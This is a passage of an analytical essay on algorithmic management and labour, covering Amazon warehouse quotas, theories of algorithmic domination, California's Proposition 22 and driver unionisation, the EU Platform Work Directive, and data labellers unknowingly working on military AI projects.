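The tricks therefore give workers little leverage, because Amazon loses little it cares about when workers use them. A coordinated slowdown might give them more, because orders have to leave on time. But Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. They suggest that scoring workers individually encourages them to game the system individually, and that Amazon's monitoring of union activity may discourage anything larger. Workers shared tricks online but rarely in person, because the pace was fast and most workstations were laid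 out in a way that isolated them. Workers can still cooperate under tight monitoring. Craig Gent's research on warehouse work, which Cheon and Erickson cite, describes a small group of workers who coordinated slowdowns.

These interviews probably exaggerate how common the tricks are, because Cheon recruited people from forums where workers discuss them. But they do show workers using their own judgment. The picker who printed barcodes did so because the computer kept sending pickers back and forth on the same trips, and she could see a quicker way.

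### Authority by proxy and machine authority

Authority by proxy is the view that an algorithmic boss only carries out the will of the people who own and configure it. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) offer a careful version in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*. They start from republican political theory, in which people are free only if nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody can interfere with their choices in ways they can't control.

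Under this definition, interference includes attaching a penalty to an option. A picker at Amazon can stop for ten minutes, but the system makes the picker risk a warning for doing so. This counts as interference even if the picker rests anyway. A manager who never gives a warning still has the power to give one, so neither good treatment nor higher pay removes domination.

Domination becomes *algorithmic* when an algorithm directly and at least partly determines how the power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a human first interpreting them or making a decision. Muldoon and Raekstad developed the idea for ride-hailing and food delivery but expect it to apply to employees as well.

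In Muldoon and Raekstad's account, the owners and managers are the ones who dominate workers. This would be true even if the system needed no human intervention, because the bosses chose to install it and keep it running. The hardest case for this view, which they borrow from another philosopher, is a legislator who sets up an oppressive regime of automata and soon dies. People are still subject to a power they can't control, though the person responsible for it is gone. Muldoon and Raekstad call this algorithmic domination too, but they take no position on the general question of whether an impersonal system can dominate anyone.

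Muldoon and Raekstad's best argument for the proxy view is that similar software can serve different people's interests. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, has an app that matches couriers with orders and calculates their routes. Because the couriers own the business, they can decide together how fast a delivery should be. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that such cooperatives may lose out to larger competitors, and that managers could come to dominate the other members.

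Other republicans, such as Philip Pettit and Robert Taylor, object to the starting point. They think workers have considerable control where the labor market is competitive enough or the state provides a basic income, because they can quit. On that view, how much Amazon dominates a picker depends a good deal on what other jobs are nearby.

The rival view, machine authority, is that the software itself has become the authority. People apply it to two different situations. In one, software produces a decision that no human made, foresaw or can explain. In the other, supervisors could overrule the software but defer to it by default.

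Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* gives the best-known argument that systems can drift in this direction. An algocracy is a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. Danaher explicitly excludes cases where computers seize power for their own ends. The argument is about public decisions, such as whom to audit for tax evasion, but its main example is Amazon's storage algorithm. Workers understand what the algorithm is for, but no human could follow how it works.

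Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate over military drones. With a human *in* the loop, a system acts only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself but a human can override it. With a human *out* of the loop, it acts by itself and nobody can override it. Amazon's statement that supervisors can override the process describes a human on the loop, but its denial that any dismissal is automatic implies a human in the loop.

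Danaher also considers the proxy objection, that an elite of managers and programmers is behind every such system. His first reply is that even the designers can stop understanding a system, especially if it learns its own rules from data or combines code from many teams. His second is that rule by a small group of experts would still be objectionable, because everyone else would be unable to take part. In the second reply, he more or less accepts the proxy view and objects to the arrangement on other grounds.

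Some writers combine the two positions. Christiaens (2024) discusses both relational and structural domination in the gig economy. Platform.coop's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* defines domination to include subjection to an impersonal system.

### Who set the target, and who can change it

Four practical questions help to decide between these views: who set the target, who can change it, who answers for it and who benefits.

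Amazon set the target. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports that the company bases its productivity measure on factors such as customer demand and location. Software may well calculate the number, but Amazon chose what to calculate and what happens to people who fall short. Workers can explain the rate in a sentence, even if some had to work it out for themselves because nobody told them about the tracking. Danaher's worry about systems that humans can't understand applies much better to the storage algorithm or Uber's pay system than to a count of items per hour.

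Amazon can also change the quota. A supervisor can correct a record or cancel a warning but apparently can't lower the quota, and a picker can do none of these things. The proxy view predicts this pattern. The picker's weak position also has a legal cause unrelated to software, since employers in almost every US state can dismiss people without giving a reason.

It is harder to say who answers for the quota. Workers have to explain their idle minutes, and supervisors their team's output. When Lecher asked the company about dismissals, its account differed from the one its lawyer had given to the NLRB. The proxy view identifies who is responsible in principle, but a dismissed worker needs to find a person who made the decision, and the lawyer's letter implies that there might not be one.

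The quotas mainly benefit Amazon and customers who want their parcels quickly. Amazon announced one-day delivery as its new standard for Prime members at around the time the Baltimore documents came out. The Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union said that workers were already struggling with 200 to 300 orders an hour over 12-hour shifts, KUOW reported. A uniform count might also benefit some workers. Danaher discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automated decisions can protect minorities from the biases of human officials. But Amazon's managers decide which gaps to excuse, so they can still show favoritism.

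The quota is a clear case of authority by proxy, but individual dismissals are less clear. If the lawyer was right, some of the 300 people in Baltimore lost their jobs without anyone at Amazon considering their circumstances. Even so, the rule was a human one, because people at Amazon had decided in advance to dismiss anyone with a certain record, much as a legislature decides to fine anyone who parks in a certain place.

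Default deference is the stronger argument for machine authority here, and it applies even when people understand the software. One of Cheon's interviewees had helped to run the picking process and tried to spread the work fairly. On busy days she forgot, and sent someone picking for ten hours without even saying hello. Trying to reach her number made her overlook what she knew about the people, though the software hadn't instructed her to ignore anyone. The proxy view is therefore right about where the number came from, but it explains little about how much judgment supervisors still use.

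The term "machine authority" is best kept for decisions that nobody can trace to a human choice of rule or target, and "deference" for cases where people could overrule the software but don't. The quota system offers some evidence of deference and almost none of machine authority. A stronger candidate for machine authority would be an AI manager that judges each case individually, as the language model that runs Andon Market did in its dismissal decision.

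### Who takes the blame

Researchers have studied who answers for a decision. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used automated systems in their jobs: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings such as scheduling and recruitment. They found that the systems had three roles. As an assistant, the software advised doctors, who made the final decision. As an arbiter, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result. As a manager, it directed the work or made recommendations that people expected one another to follow.

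They used these interviews to develop the idea of accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide them has shifted to an AI system. The asymmetry was clearest in finance. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer could not explain why the system had approved one applicant and refused a friend in a very similar situation.

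The management interviews bear more directly on deference. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually accepted the system's recommendation, and that anyone who chose differently had to justify it to the team. A crew member at a chain said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred. In this tiny group, a senior professional deferred more than a crew member did.

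Five people are too few to show how common any of this is. The examples of each role came almost entirely from one kind of workplace, so Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the bankers' difficulties came from the system's role or from banking. They did not interview the people who chose the systems. They cite another 2026 study, by Özdemir and colleagues, which found that frontline supervisors under algorithmic management take responsibility for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

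A warehouse picker can be in a similar position. The software chooses the route, and a broken conveyor may stop the work, but any resulting drop in the pick rate is recorded under the picker's name.

When such a system fails badly, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technological system rather than a person.

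One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes and that designers had left out the instrument the operators needed.

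Accountability-authority asymmetry can be part of an ordinary working day, while a moral crumple zone appears when something goes wrong and people look for someone to blame. Both are compatible with authority by proxy, and owners who act through software benefit from a crumple zone because it draws attention away from their own choices.

Amazon replies that supervisors can override the system. If so, a supervisor who fails to stop a wrongful dismissal is partly at fault. That is fair if supervisors have time to look into each case, can see what caused the low rate, and can excuse it without damaging their own figures. Otherwise, the override makes them responsible for decisions they have little control over. The Amsterdam appeal court had a similar doubt about Uber's human reviewers.

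## California's Proposition 22: platform companies writing the law of their own work

Unlike Amazon's pickers, Uber's American drivers are contractors, and federal law gives contractors no minimum wage, overtime or right to bargain collectively. Much of the drivers' weakness comes from this legal status rather than from the software. But in California, the companies that run the software also wrote the law on the drivers' status, Proposition 22, a ballot measure that voters approved in November 2020.

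### From a court ruling to a ballot measure

In 2018 California's highest court decided *Dynamex*, a case about a delivery company's drivers. Under the "ABC test" in that ruling, a worker is a contractor only if the hiring company proves that the worker is free from its control and direction, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. A ride-hailing company will struggle to meet the second condition, since its customers pay it for rides. Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5) wrote the test into statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2019, and it took effect in January 2020.

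The platforms had begun preparing for a ballot campaign while the bill was still before the Legislature. On August 30, 2019, DoorDash, Lyft and Uber each put $30 million into campaign accounts, according to *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*, an entry in Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections. A Lyft spokesperson said the companies still wanted a deal but were confident about "bringing this issue to the voters if necessary". They filed the initiative in October.

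Uber and Lyft continued to treat drivers as contractors. On August 10, 2020, a San Francisco court ruled that this violated AB 5, and both companies warned that they might suspend service in California. An appeals court upheld the ruling on October 22 and gave the companies 30 days to comply, unless voters approved Proposition 22 first.

Twelve days later, voters approved Proposition 22 by 58.6% to 41.4%. The campaign in favor raised $205.4 million, a state record for an initiative at the time, and nearly all of it came from Uber, DoorDash, Lyft, Instacart and Postmates. Opponents, mainly labor unions, raised $18.9 million. Supporters therefore raised almost $21 for each yes vote, while opponents raised less than $3 for each no vote.

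The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and several drivers then sued. They argued that an ordinary ballot measure could not take drivers out of workers' compensation, which pays people injured at work, because California's constitution gives the Legislature "unlimited" power to create that system. A trial judge agreed in August 2021 and struck down all of Proposition 22, but the Court of Appeal reversed most of that decision in March 2023. On July 25, 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously sided with the companies in *Castellanos v. State of California*, holding that the Legislature shares its power over workers' compensation with the voters.

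The companies won, but the ruling was narrow. The justices did not decide whether the Legislature could give drivers workers' compensation while keeping them as contractors, or whether the measure's strict rules on amendment could lawfully prevent it from doing so.

### What the measure says about control

Drivers are contractors under Proposition 22 as long as the company does not set their hours, make them accept any particular request, stop them from working for other apps between jobs, or bar them from other lawful work.

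These freedoms are real, and they most clearly separate driving for Uber from a job with shifts. But a platform can respect all of them and still decide what each trip pays, who gets the offer, what the driver sees before accepting it and how low a rating leads to deactivation. AB 5 required companies to prove that workers were free from their control in general. Proposition 22 replaced that test with a short list of controls that companies must give up. These are controls a human supervisor would use, and a platform can direct drivers without them by using offers and scores.

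The measure also limits the Legislature's power to amend it. Most amendments must further the measure's purpose and win the votes of seven-eighths of the members of each house. Six of the 40 state senators can therefore block a change, whereas AB 5 needed only an ordinary majority to pass. Even a unanimous Legislature can't change the clause on contractor status without going back to the voters, because under the measure no statute amending that clause counts as furthering its purpose.

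In exchange, drivers got some benefits that contractors usually lack, including accident insurance, a health stipend, a right to appeal termination and minimum earnings.

### One driver's hourly floor

If a driver's earnings, excluding tips, fall below a floor, the company must make up the difference. The floor is 120% of the minimum wage for each hour of engaged time, plus 30 cents (adjusted for inflation since 2021) for each engaged mile. Engaged time runs from accepting a request to completing it. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2020) told voters that the guarantee did not cover time spent waiting.

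IVN, a news site, reported before the vote that drivers usually spent 28% to 33% of their time on the apps waiting. Suppose a driver is online for ten hours and waits for three of them, and the minimum wage is $15.

| | Without waiting time | With waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours counted | 7 | 10 |
| Guaranteed earnings, before mileage | $126 | $126 |
| Hourly floor | $18.00 | $12.60 |
| Share of the minimum wage | 120% | 84% |

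A driver who waits an average of more than ten minutes per hour is therefore guaranteed less than the ordinary minimum wage. The British drivers in the Uber pay audit spent nearly half of their available time waiting after dynamic pricing was introduced. At that rate, California's formula would guarantee them about 64% of the minimum wage.

The mileage payment has a similar gap. If the driver covers 100 miles on jobs and 40 between them, the company owes $30 for mileage. If the car costs 50 cents a mile to run, the day's driving costs $70. After these costs, the driver is guaranteed $86 for ten hours, or $8.60 an hour. Drivers can earn more than the floor.

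There is a reasonable case for leaving out waiting time. Drivers choose when to log in, may have two apps open at once and can refuse work. A company that paid for every logged-in hour would probably limit who could log in. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, similarly argued that if drivers were employees, Uber would have full-time jobs for only a small fraction of them and fares would rise.

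Drivers can be paid for waiting without having to work shifts. New York City sets minimum rates per mile and per minute that account for waiting time and expenses, and drivers there can still use several apps, according to *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026), a statement by the California drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United.

The health stipend depends on engaged time too. Drivers who average at least 25 engaged hours a week get 82% of the average premium on the state's insurance exchange, and those with 15 to 25 hours get 41%. When waiting takes up 30% of online time, a driver must be online for nearly 36 hours a week to get the full stipend. The campaign for Proposition 22 told voters that more than 80% of drivers worked less than 20 hours a week. If so, fewer than a fifth of drivers could get the full stipend, though many of the others may have had insurance from another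 job.

### Why estimates of earnings differ

Independent estimates of drivers' take-home pay are low. A 2024 study by the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley found median net earnings of $7.12 an hour before tips in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Capital & Main, a nonprofit news outlet that receives money from SEIU. Rideshare Drivers United puts the average at under $6 after expenses and waiting time, but its figure deserves more caution than the university's because the group campaigns for the repeal of Proposition 22.

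Uber leaves waiting time out of its count of hours, which produces much higher hourly figures. If the driver in the example takes in $200 over those ten hours, Uber's method gives $28.57 an hour before costs. A researcher who subtracts the $70 for the car and divides by all ten hours gets $13. A study's choice of hours and costs may therefore affect its result more than who paid for it, although a company has a clear reason to prefer Uber's method.

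The second method is better for deciding whether the floor replaces a minimum wage, because an employee in a quiet shop is paid for the time between customers and doesn't have to run a car for the employer.

### The campaign inside the app

The companies could also reach drivers and customers directly through their apps. Hector Castellanos, an Uber driver who later became the lead plaintiff against the measure, told KQED, a public broadcaster, that in the fall of 2020 he saw a pop-up 25 or 30 times a day with two buttons, "Yes on Prop 22" and "Okay". He opposed the measure. After an accident while driving for Lyft, he had been unable to work for eight months and had received no workers' compensation. His oldest daughter had left college to help pay the bills.

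Uber said that the pop-up should have appeared only once, when a driver went offline. But drivers who switch between apps may go offline many times a day. Uber's passengers saw messages saying that their drivers supported the measure. DoorDash supplied restaurants with delivery bags with the campaign's slogan on them, so couriers had to carry it to customers' doors. Instacart asked its workers to add stickers to orders but stopped after a backlash.

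Uber told Vice that on October 7 it had toned down the message shown to drivers, letting them click "Get the Facts" or close it, and that it had later stopped showing pop-ups to customers. Some drivers told Vice they had continued to receive the old version.

California law forbids employers to control or direct their employees' political activities. David Levine, a law professor, told KQED that the companies might have broken this law. The companies argued that it did not protect drivers because they were contractors. Drivers sued Uber over its pro-Prop 22 messages that October (Bellon, 2020, Reuters). A judge let the messages continue and criticized the drivers for infringing on Uber's freedom of speech (Hawkins, 2020, *Uber can continue to push pro-Prop 22 messages at drivers*).

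Drivers had to click through pop-ups that promoted keeping them contractors before they could continue. They would have had a much better case against the pop-ups if they had been employees, so their disputed status affected the campaign over that status.

### Turning economic power into legal power

Critics saw a pattern that could spread to other places. Controlling work through an app brings a company money and daily contact with its workers and customers. The company then uses that money and contact to win a law that protects its control. Meredith Whittaker and Veena Dubal called the campaign "a political template" for corporate lawmaking. Khosrowshahi promised to "more loudly advocate for new laws like Prop 22", and Lyft's policy chief called the measure a model that could be replicated.

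The companies' control of the work was only loosely linked to the money behind the campaign. Whittaker and Dubal pointed out that the companies had yet to make a profit. Much of the campaign money presumably came from investors who expected profits later, rather than from the companies' share of fares. This is more worrying in one way, because a company can buy a favorable law before its control of the work becomes profitable.

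Industries can fund expensive ballot campaigns without using algorithmic management. The Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California’s ballot measure battles* ranks Proposition 22 first among the state's ten most expensive ballot fights, and the others include contests over energy, prescription drug prices and casinos.

The companies' ability to reach workers and customers depends more directly on the software. A factory owner could put a leaflet in the pay packets, but workers could throw it away, and the owner could not address each customer in the middle of a purchase. Platform companies could use their apps to put messages in front of both groups at almost no cost. Nobody seems to have measured how many votes these messages won.

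Besides their $205 million, the companies drew power from the many people who had come to rely on their apps for rides, meals or income. When Uber and Lyft warned that they might suspend service, voters had reason to think it would affect them. An ordinary taxi firm could not have made that threat, because its passengers would have called another firm.

The measure might have passed even with much less money. Many people liked cheap rides, and many drivers valued choosing their hours. The campaign cited surveys in which drivers preferred contractor status by four to one. It had reason to pick favorable surveys, but the study of Uber drivers' working hours also found that drivers valued flexibility highly. It is therefore unclear from the vote how much the companies' money and reach added, but they were able to put a law they had designed before voters after losing in the Legislature and while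 they were losing in court.

People made all of these decisions. Executives funded the measure, lawyers drafted it and voters passed it, so this is a clear case of authority by proxy. Writers who fear that economic and political losses will reinforce each other can cite Proposition 22 as an example of companies shaping the state, but not of software doing so.

### The union law and its price

The companies' hold on the law in California weakened somewhat after 2020, partly because of the lawsuit they had won, so their advantage did not simply reinforce itself.

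Proposition 22 classed any law that let an organization bargain for drivers as an amendment, so such a law needed a seven-eighths vote. The Court of Appeal struck down that rule in 2023 but upheld the rest of the measure. Because federal labor law excludes contractors, the state was free to create a bargaining system for them. It did so through Assembly Bill 1340 (AB 1340), which Newsom signed on October 3, 2025. The law covers more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers, according to the California Assembly Democrats (2025).

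Uber at first opposed the bill, saying it was "in direct conflict with Proposition 22" (quoted in California Senate Committee on Transportation, 2025). Bloomberg Government reported that on August 29, 2025, Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition in return for support for a second bill that would lower their insurance costs.

The second bill, SB 371, cut the insurance that ride-hailing companies must provide for crashes in which the motorist at fault has too little insurance or none. When a passenger is in the car, the required cover fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). Uber argues in *Reforming Insurance in California, and the Future of Rideshare in the State* that mandatory insurance took about a third of each fare and that the old requirement was excessive. Lower fares may well bring drivers more trips.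 But people badly hurt by an uninsured motorist now have much less cover, so the deal that gave drivers bargaining rights left some people who had no say in it worse off.

AB 1340 addresses the problem of how unions can reach drivers. The version that the Senate committee analyzed in July 2025 required companies to give the state a list of drivers with their contact details, which a union could get if it had the support of 10% of active drivers. Companies also had to send drivers official notices about the union by email, by text and through their usual channel. For Uber, that channel is the app, which it had used five years earlier to campaign for Proposition 22.

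The threshold for recognition was 30% of active drivers. The July version defined active drivers as those who had given at least the median number of rides among drivers with 20 or more in six months, so the threshold was about 15% of all drivers with 20 or more rides. Such a low threshold makes it feasible to organize workers who come and go and share no workplace. It also means that a union can represent hundreds of thousands of people who never signed up for it.

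California's labor relations board certified the SEIU-backed California Gig Workers Union on September 9, 2026. In late September, the union was planning to survey drivers about their priorities before it began negotiations (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). One Lyft driver told Leathley that his biggest worry was his shrinking share of each fare.

The July version of the bill required companies to bargain over earnings, benefits and deactivations. Drivers who get a contract could therefore gain a way to challenge deactivations as well as better pay. The law doesn't require Uber or Lyft to agree to a contract, according to Capital & Main. Both companies have promised to cooperate, but Amazon's workers on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 and still have no contract. California's drivers can at least complain to a state board instead of the federal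 one. But lawmakers forgot to include a way to enforce the board's decisions, and a 2026 bill, AB 2682, was meant to add one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Rideshare Drivers United, which wanted to represent the drivers itself, is more skeptical. AB 1340 requires a union to have experience negotiating contracts, which a group of contractors without bargaining rights would have had little chance to gain. The group also warns that, if its estimate of drivers' earnings is right, the new union would have to triple their pay just to reach the minimum wage, where most unions start bargaining.

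Drivers are still contractors, and the pay formula and the seven-eighths rule for amending it remain in force. The companies conceded that drivers could bargain but kept the contractor status that makes bargaining necessary. Their losses came from a court, a governor and a large established union, rather than from drivers refusing trips. This fits the earlier evidence that platform workers have trouble sustaining a campaign on their own. It also means that the law can restore some leverage that the app has weakened.

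### Massachusetts and the European Union

A ballot measure can also favor drivers. In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, which made the state the first to let ride-hailing drivers unionize, according to LexisNexis' *CA's New Rideshare Driver Unionization Law* (2025). The state certified App Drivers Union as the bargaining representative for all such drivers on May 22, 2026, after verifying that at least 25% of active drivers supported it, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Certification of Exclusive Bargaining Representative* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law that August, but none of these laws makes drivers employees.

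The EU's Platform Work Directive requires national law to presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. AB 5 had also put the burden of proof on the company. The directive's rules on automated decisions apply whether or not the worker is an employee. National governments adopted the directive on October 14, 2024, with only Germany abstaining, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog.

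Most EU governments have not put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*): Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Just before the deadline, about half of the states without a law were debating one (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Late governments risk fines, but a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing protections.

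The delay helps the platforms, but it is weak evidence that they can use money to get the laws they want, as they did in California. Their lobbying may have contributed, but as *Thoughts of a European* points out, a government can delay a directive just by doing nothing, and it might do that for many reasons.

Employee status may not be enough either. Some food delivery riders in Germany already have employment contracts, but with subcontractors instead of the platform. Germany's upper house has called for a draft law and suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labor in the industry. Without a ban, a platform can keep directing riders through its app while their legal employer is another company, which may have no say over how the app works.

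## Drone-image labelling and other data work whose purpose workers cannot see

Many people who prepare data for AI systems don't know which company wants their work, or why. A food courier whose legal employer is a subcontractor at least knows which platform sends the orders.

In 2017 some data workers unknowingly helped to build an American military program. Project Maven was a Pentagon effort to develop AI that could help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets, and Google had a contract for part of it. The AI learned to distinguish buildings, trees and vehicles by training on images in which people had marked them. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) show that in October 2017 Google sent overhead images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight. The company ran a platform where people around the world could sign up for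 very small tasks. Sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Pleskow said that customers could show their names but that most stayed anonymous.

### From a project to a task on a screen

Task fragmentation is the division of a job into pieces so small that the people doing them cannot see what the whole is for. On a typical platform, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the client sets the number of workers and the time each may take, then designs the layout of the task. The platform gives the tasks to whoever comes first. A worker needs an image, a list of labels and some rules for hard cases, but does not need the client's name.

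The rules can be very detailed. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes an assignment to label clothing in which it was unclear whether a reflection in a mirror, a suit of armor or swimming fins should count. Labelers may learn a great deal about what counts as clothing without learning anything about who requested the labels.

Data workers are often not told who the client is. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. These companies often advertise projects under nicknames. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes one project, called "Spoofy Doo", that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage. The listing did not name the buyer.

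Workers can't tell what their labels are for when the instructions explain how to label something but not why. Former Figure Eight workers told The Intercept that they usually got a reason, but only a vague one, such as helping machines to recognize a product. Workers also can't see who is doing the rest of the work, because each person receives tasks alone.

Supervisors may know little more than workers about what the data is for. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of data annotation, describes a supervisor called Ali who chose the annotators for a project on damaged cars, briefed them and answered their questions. Ali did not know what product the client was planning and had not asked, because clients' instructions normally contained "all we need". Only the annotation company's founder could say anything about the client, and even she was vague.

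The hidden human labor behind services that look automatic is commonly called "ghost work," after the 2019 book *Ghost Work* by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They compared it to older kinds of piecework, such as sewing at home for a clothing manufacturer, and argued that automation keeps creating new tasks for people as it takes over old ones. They also found that workers often helped one another through forums and by phone, even though the platforms kept them apart.

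### Somali recordings and Kenyan contracts

The best-documented recent case is Appen, an Australian company that reports a workforce of a million people who speak over 500 languages. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, draws on interviews with workers and nine former Appen managers, and on US military contracts worth $17 million that Appen held between 2005 and 2020. One contract was for a database of Somali telephone conversations and transcriptions, and another was for Air Force research on "speech and audio exploitation technologies".

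International sanctions made it hard to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya, where many had fled to escape war. One of them, Ismail (not his real name), worked from a refugee camp at various times between 2015 and 2018. He transcribed recordings exactly, including interruptions and background noise. A two-minute clip might be about a market and the next about security in a city. He and his friends asked one another what the work was about and couldn't tell. The platform also hid the project manager's name.

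The investigation's title claims more than its evidence supports. The reporters could not establish whether any recording Ismail transcribed went to the military, and one military unit answered their records request with 720 fully redacted pages. But a transcriber in a refugee camp has very little chance of connecting a task to its buyer if reporters who have the contracts can't. A former manager of Somali teams knew that some clients were military agencies but not always what they wanted the data for. On one project he felt uncomfortably like "part of a war somewhere" and couldn't get further answers.

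The Bureau had reported a similar case in 2024. Workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped build AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia, according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*.

Some people with office jobs and written contracts also lack basic facts about their work. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports on five workers in Kenya and Nigeria who, with the researchers' help, used the GDPR to request their data from two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance, as Uber drivers had done with their own data. Four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment. One document listed the worker's job as "Swahili customer service representative grade A". This worker was told at hiring that the job would only involve translation, but it included moderating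 content and training others to do so, which exposed the worker to potentially traumatic material. Another worker's description of duties never used the words "content moderation".

Five workers can't represent an industry, and these five had already spoken publicly about their working conditions. But the companies supplied the documents, so the evidence doesn't depend on the workers' memories.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 81 data workers, nearly all of them content moderators, reached through a union's network. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 82.5% reported fear of reprisal for speaking up, 66.7% strict confidentiality agreements and 63.5% unclear job expectations. Most respondents were out of work at the time, and the union was already campaigning against the industry's conditions,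 so the survey probably missed many satisfied workers. It also did not ask whether workers knew who the client was, so it is better evidence of pressure to keep quiet than of ignorance about the client.

Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing companies use human managers, while crowdwork platforms use algorithmic management. Workers under both systems lacked basic information about their jobs, so algorithmic management can't be the only cause of this lack.

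### What workers can't do without knowing the purpose

When data workers can guess what a task is for, they may refuse it on grounds of conscience. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, recalls marking whales, cranes and tortoises on aerial and satellite images for a client called GeoHIVE on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kauffman had studied geology and enjoyed the work. One day the task was to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and lone tire tracks in a desert. Each set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. Kauffman completed a few sets, felt uneasy and stopped. GeoHIVE turned out to belong to Maxar, a company with contracts from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. Kauffman never learned what the border images were for.

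Other tasks give workers fewer clues about their purpose. In *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’*, Miceli (2025) describes meeting Fatma, a 21-year-old Syrian refugee, at a data-labeling company in Bulgaria in 2019. Fatma was separating cars from people and trees from bushes in satellite images, and she thought the buildings and vehicles looked familiar. Her manager said that the company refused work on warfare and that the client made autonomous piloting systems for air transport. The client's website supported this but also said the technology was used in drones, including some for surveillance.

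Refusing tasks is hard for people who need the money. Three-quarters of the Egyptian data workers surveyed in *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) depended on platforms to pay their bills, though some still turned down tasks on moral grounds.

Kauffman proposes letting workers opt out of projects on weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask workers whether they own an iPhone and exclude those who don't from some tasks, so an opt-out checkbox would be easy to add. It would help most when a client has one use in mind. But Appen also built a catalog of speech and text datasets to sell to many buyers, and when workers record or label such a dataset, nobody may know all the ways it will be used.

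Workers can blow the whistle only on what they know about. Miceli writes that in 2022 Venezuelan data workers disclosed that Roomba vacuum cleaners took pictures inside people's homes, which human workers then viewed. Those workers could see the problem in the pictures, but the labelers on Project Maven saw aerial images that gave them no reason to warn anybody. Workers who do learn something may be afraid to repeat it. The confidentiality agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted for five years after the job ended, and let the company seek a court order against a worker.

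Workers who don't know what their data is for also have trouble judging what their work is worth. Somali speakers were useful to Appen because so little Somali data existed, and scarce skills usually give people leverage. But a transcriber who doesn't know the buyer can't tell how much it needs the data. Ismail remembered the pay as good at the time. Another project paid people $25 in the US, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India for photos and videos of their identity documents, Dias reports. That pattern suggests the client based pay on what people in each country would accept rather than on what the data was worth to it. Knowing the client would have given workers some basis for asking for more, though it might not have raised anyone's pay, since many of these workers had few other options.

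Organizing is also harder, because even a large group will struggle to put pressure on a client it can't name. Appen's terms of use also tell workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats. People set up such groups anyway, and one Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues they had started about 20 on Facebook and WhatsApp. Another recalled that people who complained together about a rate cut "took a ban".

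### Google's employees knew

Google's employees objected when they found out about Maven. TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones* reports that more than 3,100 of them petitioned the chief executive in April 2018 to end the work, and that the company announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Several people resigned. The Intercept reported that executives had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, while internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. The employees therefore made Google give up much of the business it expected, although it did not promise to avoid military work in future.

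Pleskow had not heard of any complaints from Figure Eight's workers, even after Maven became public. The workers may not have realized they had worked on it.

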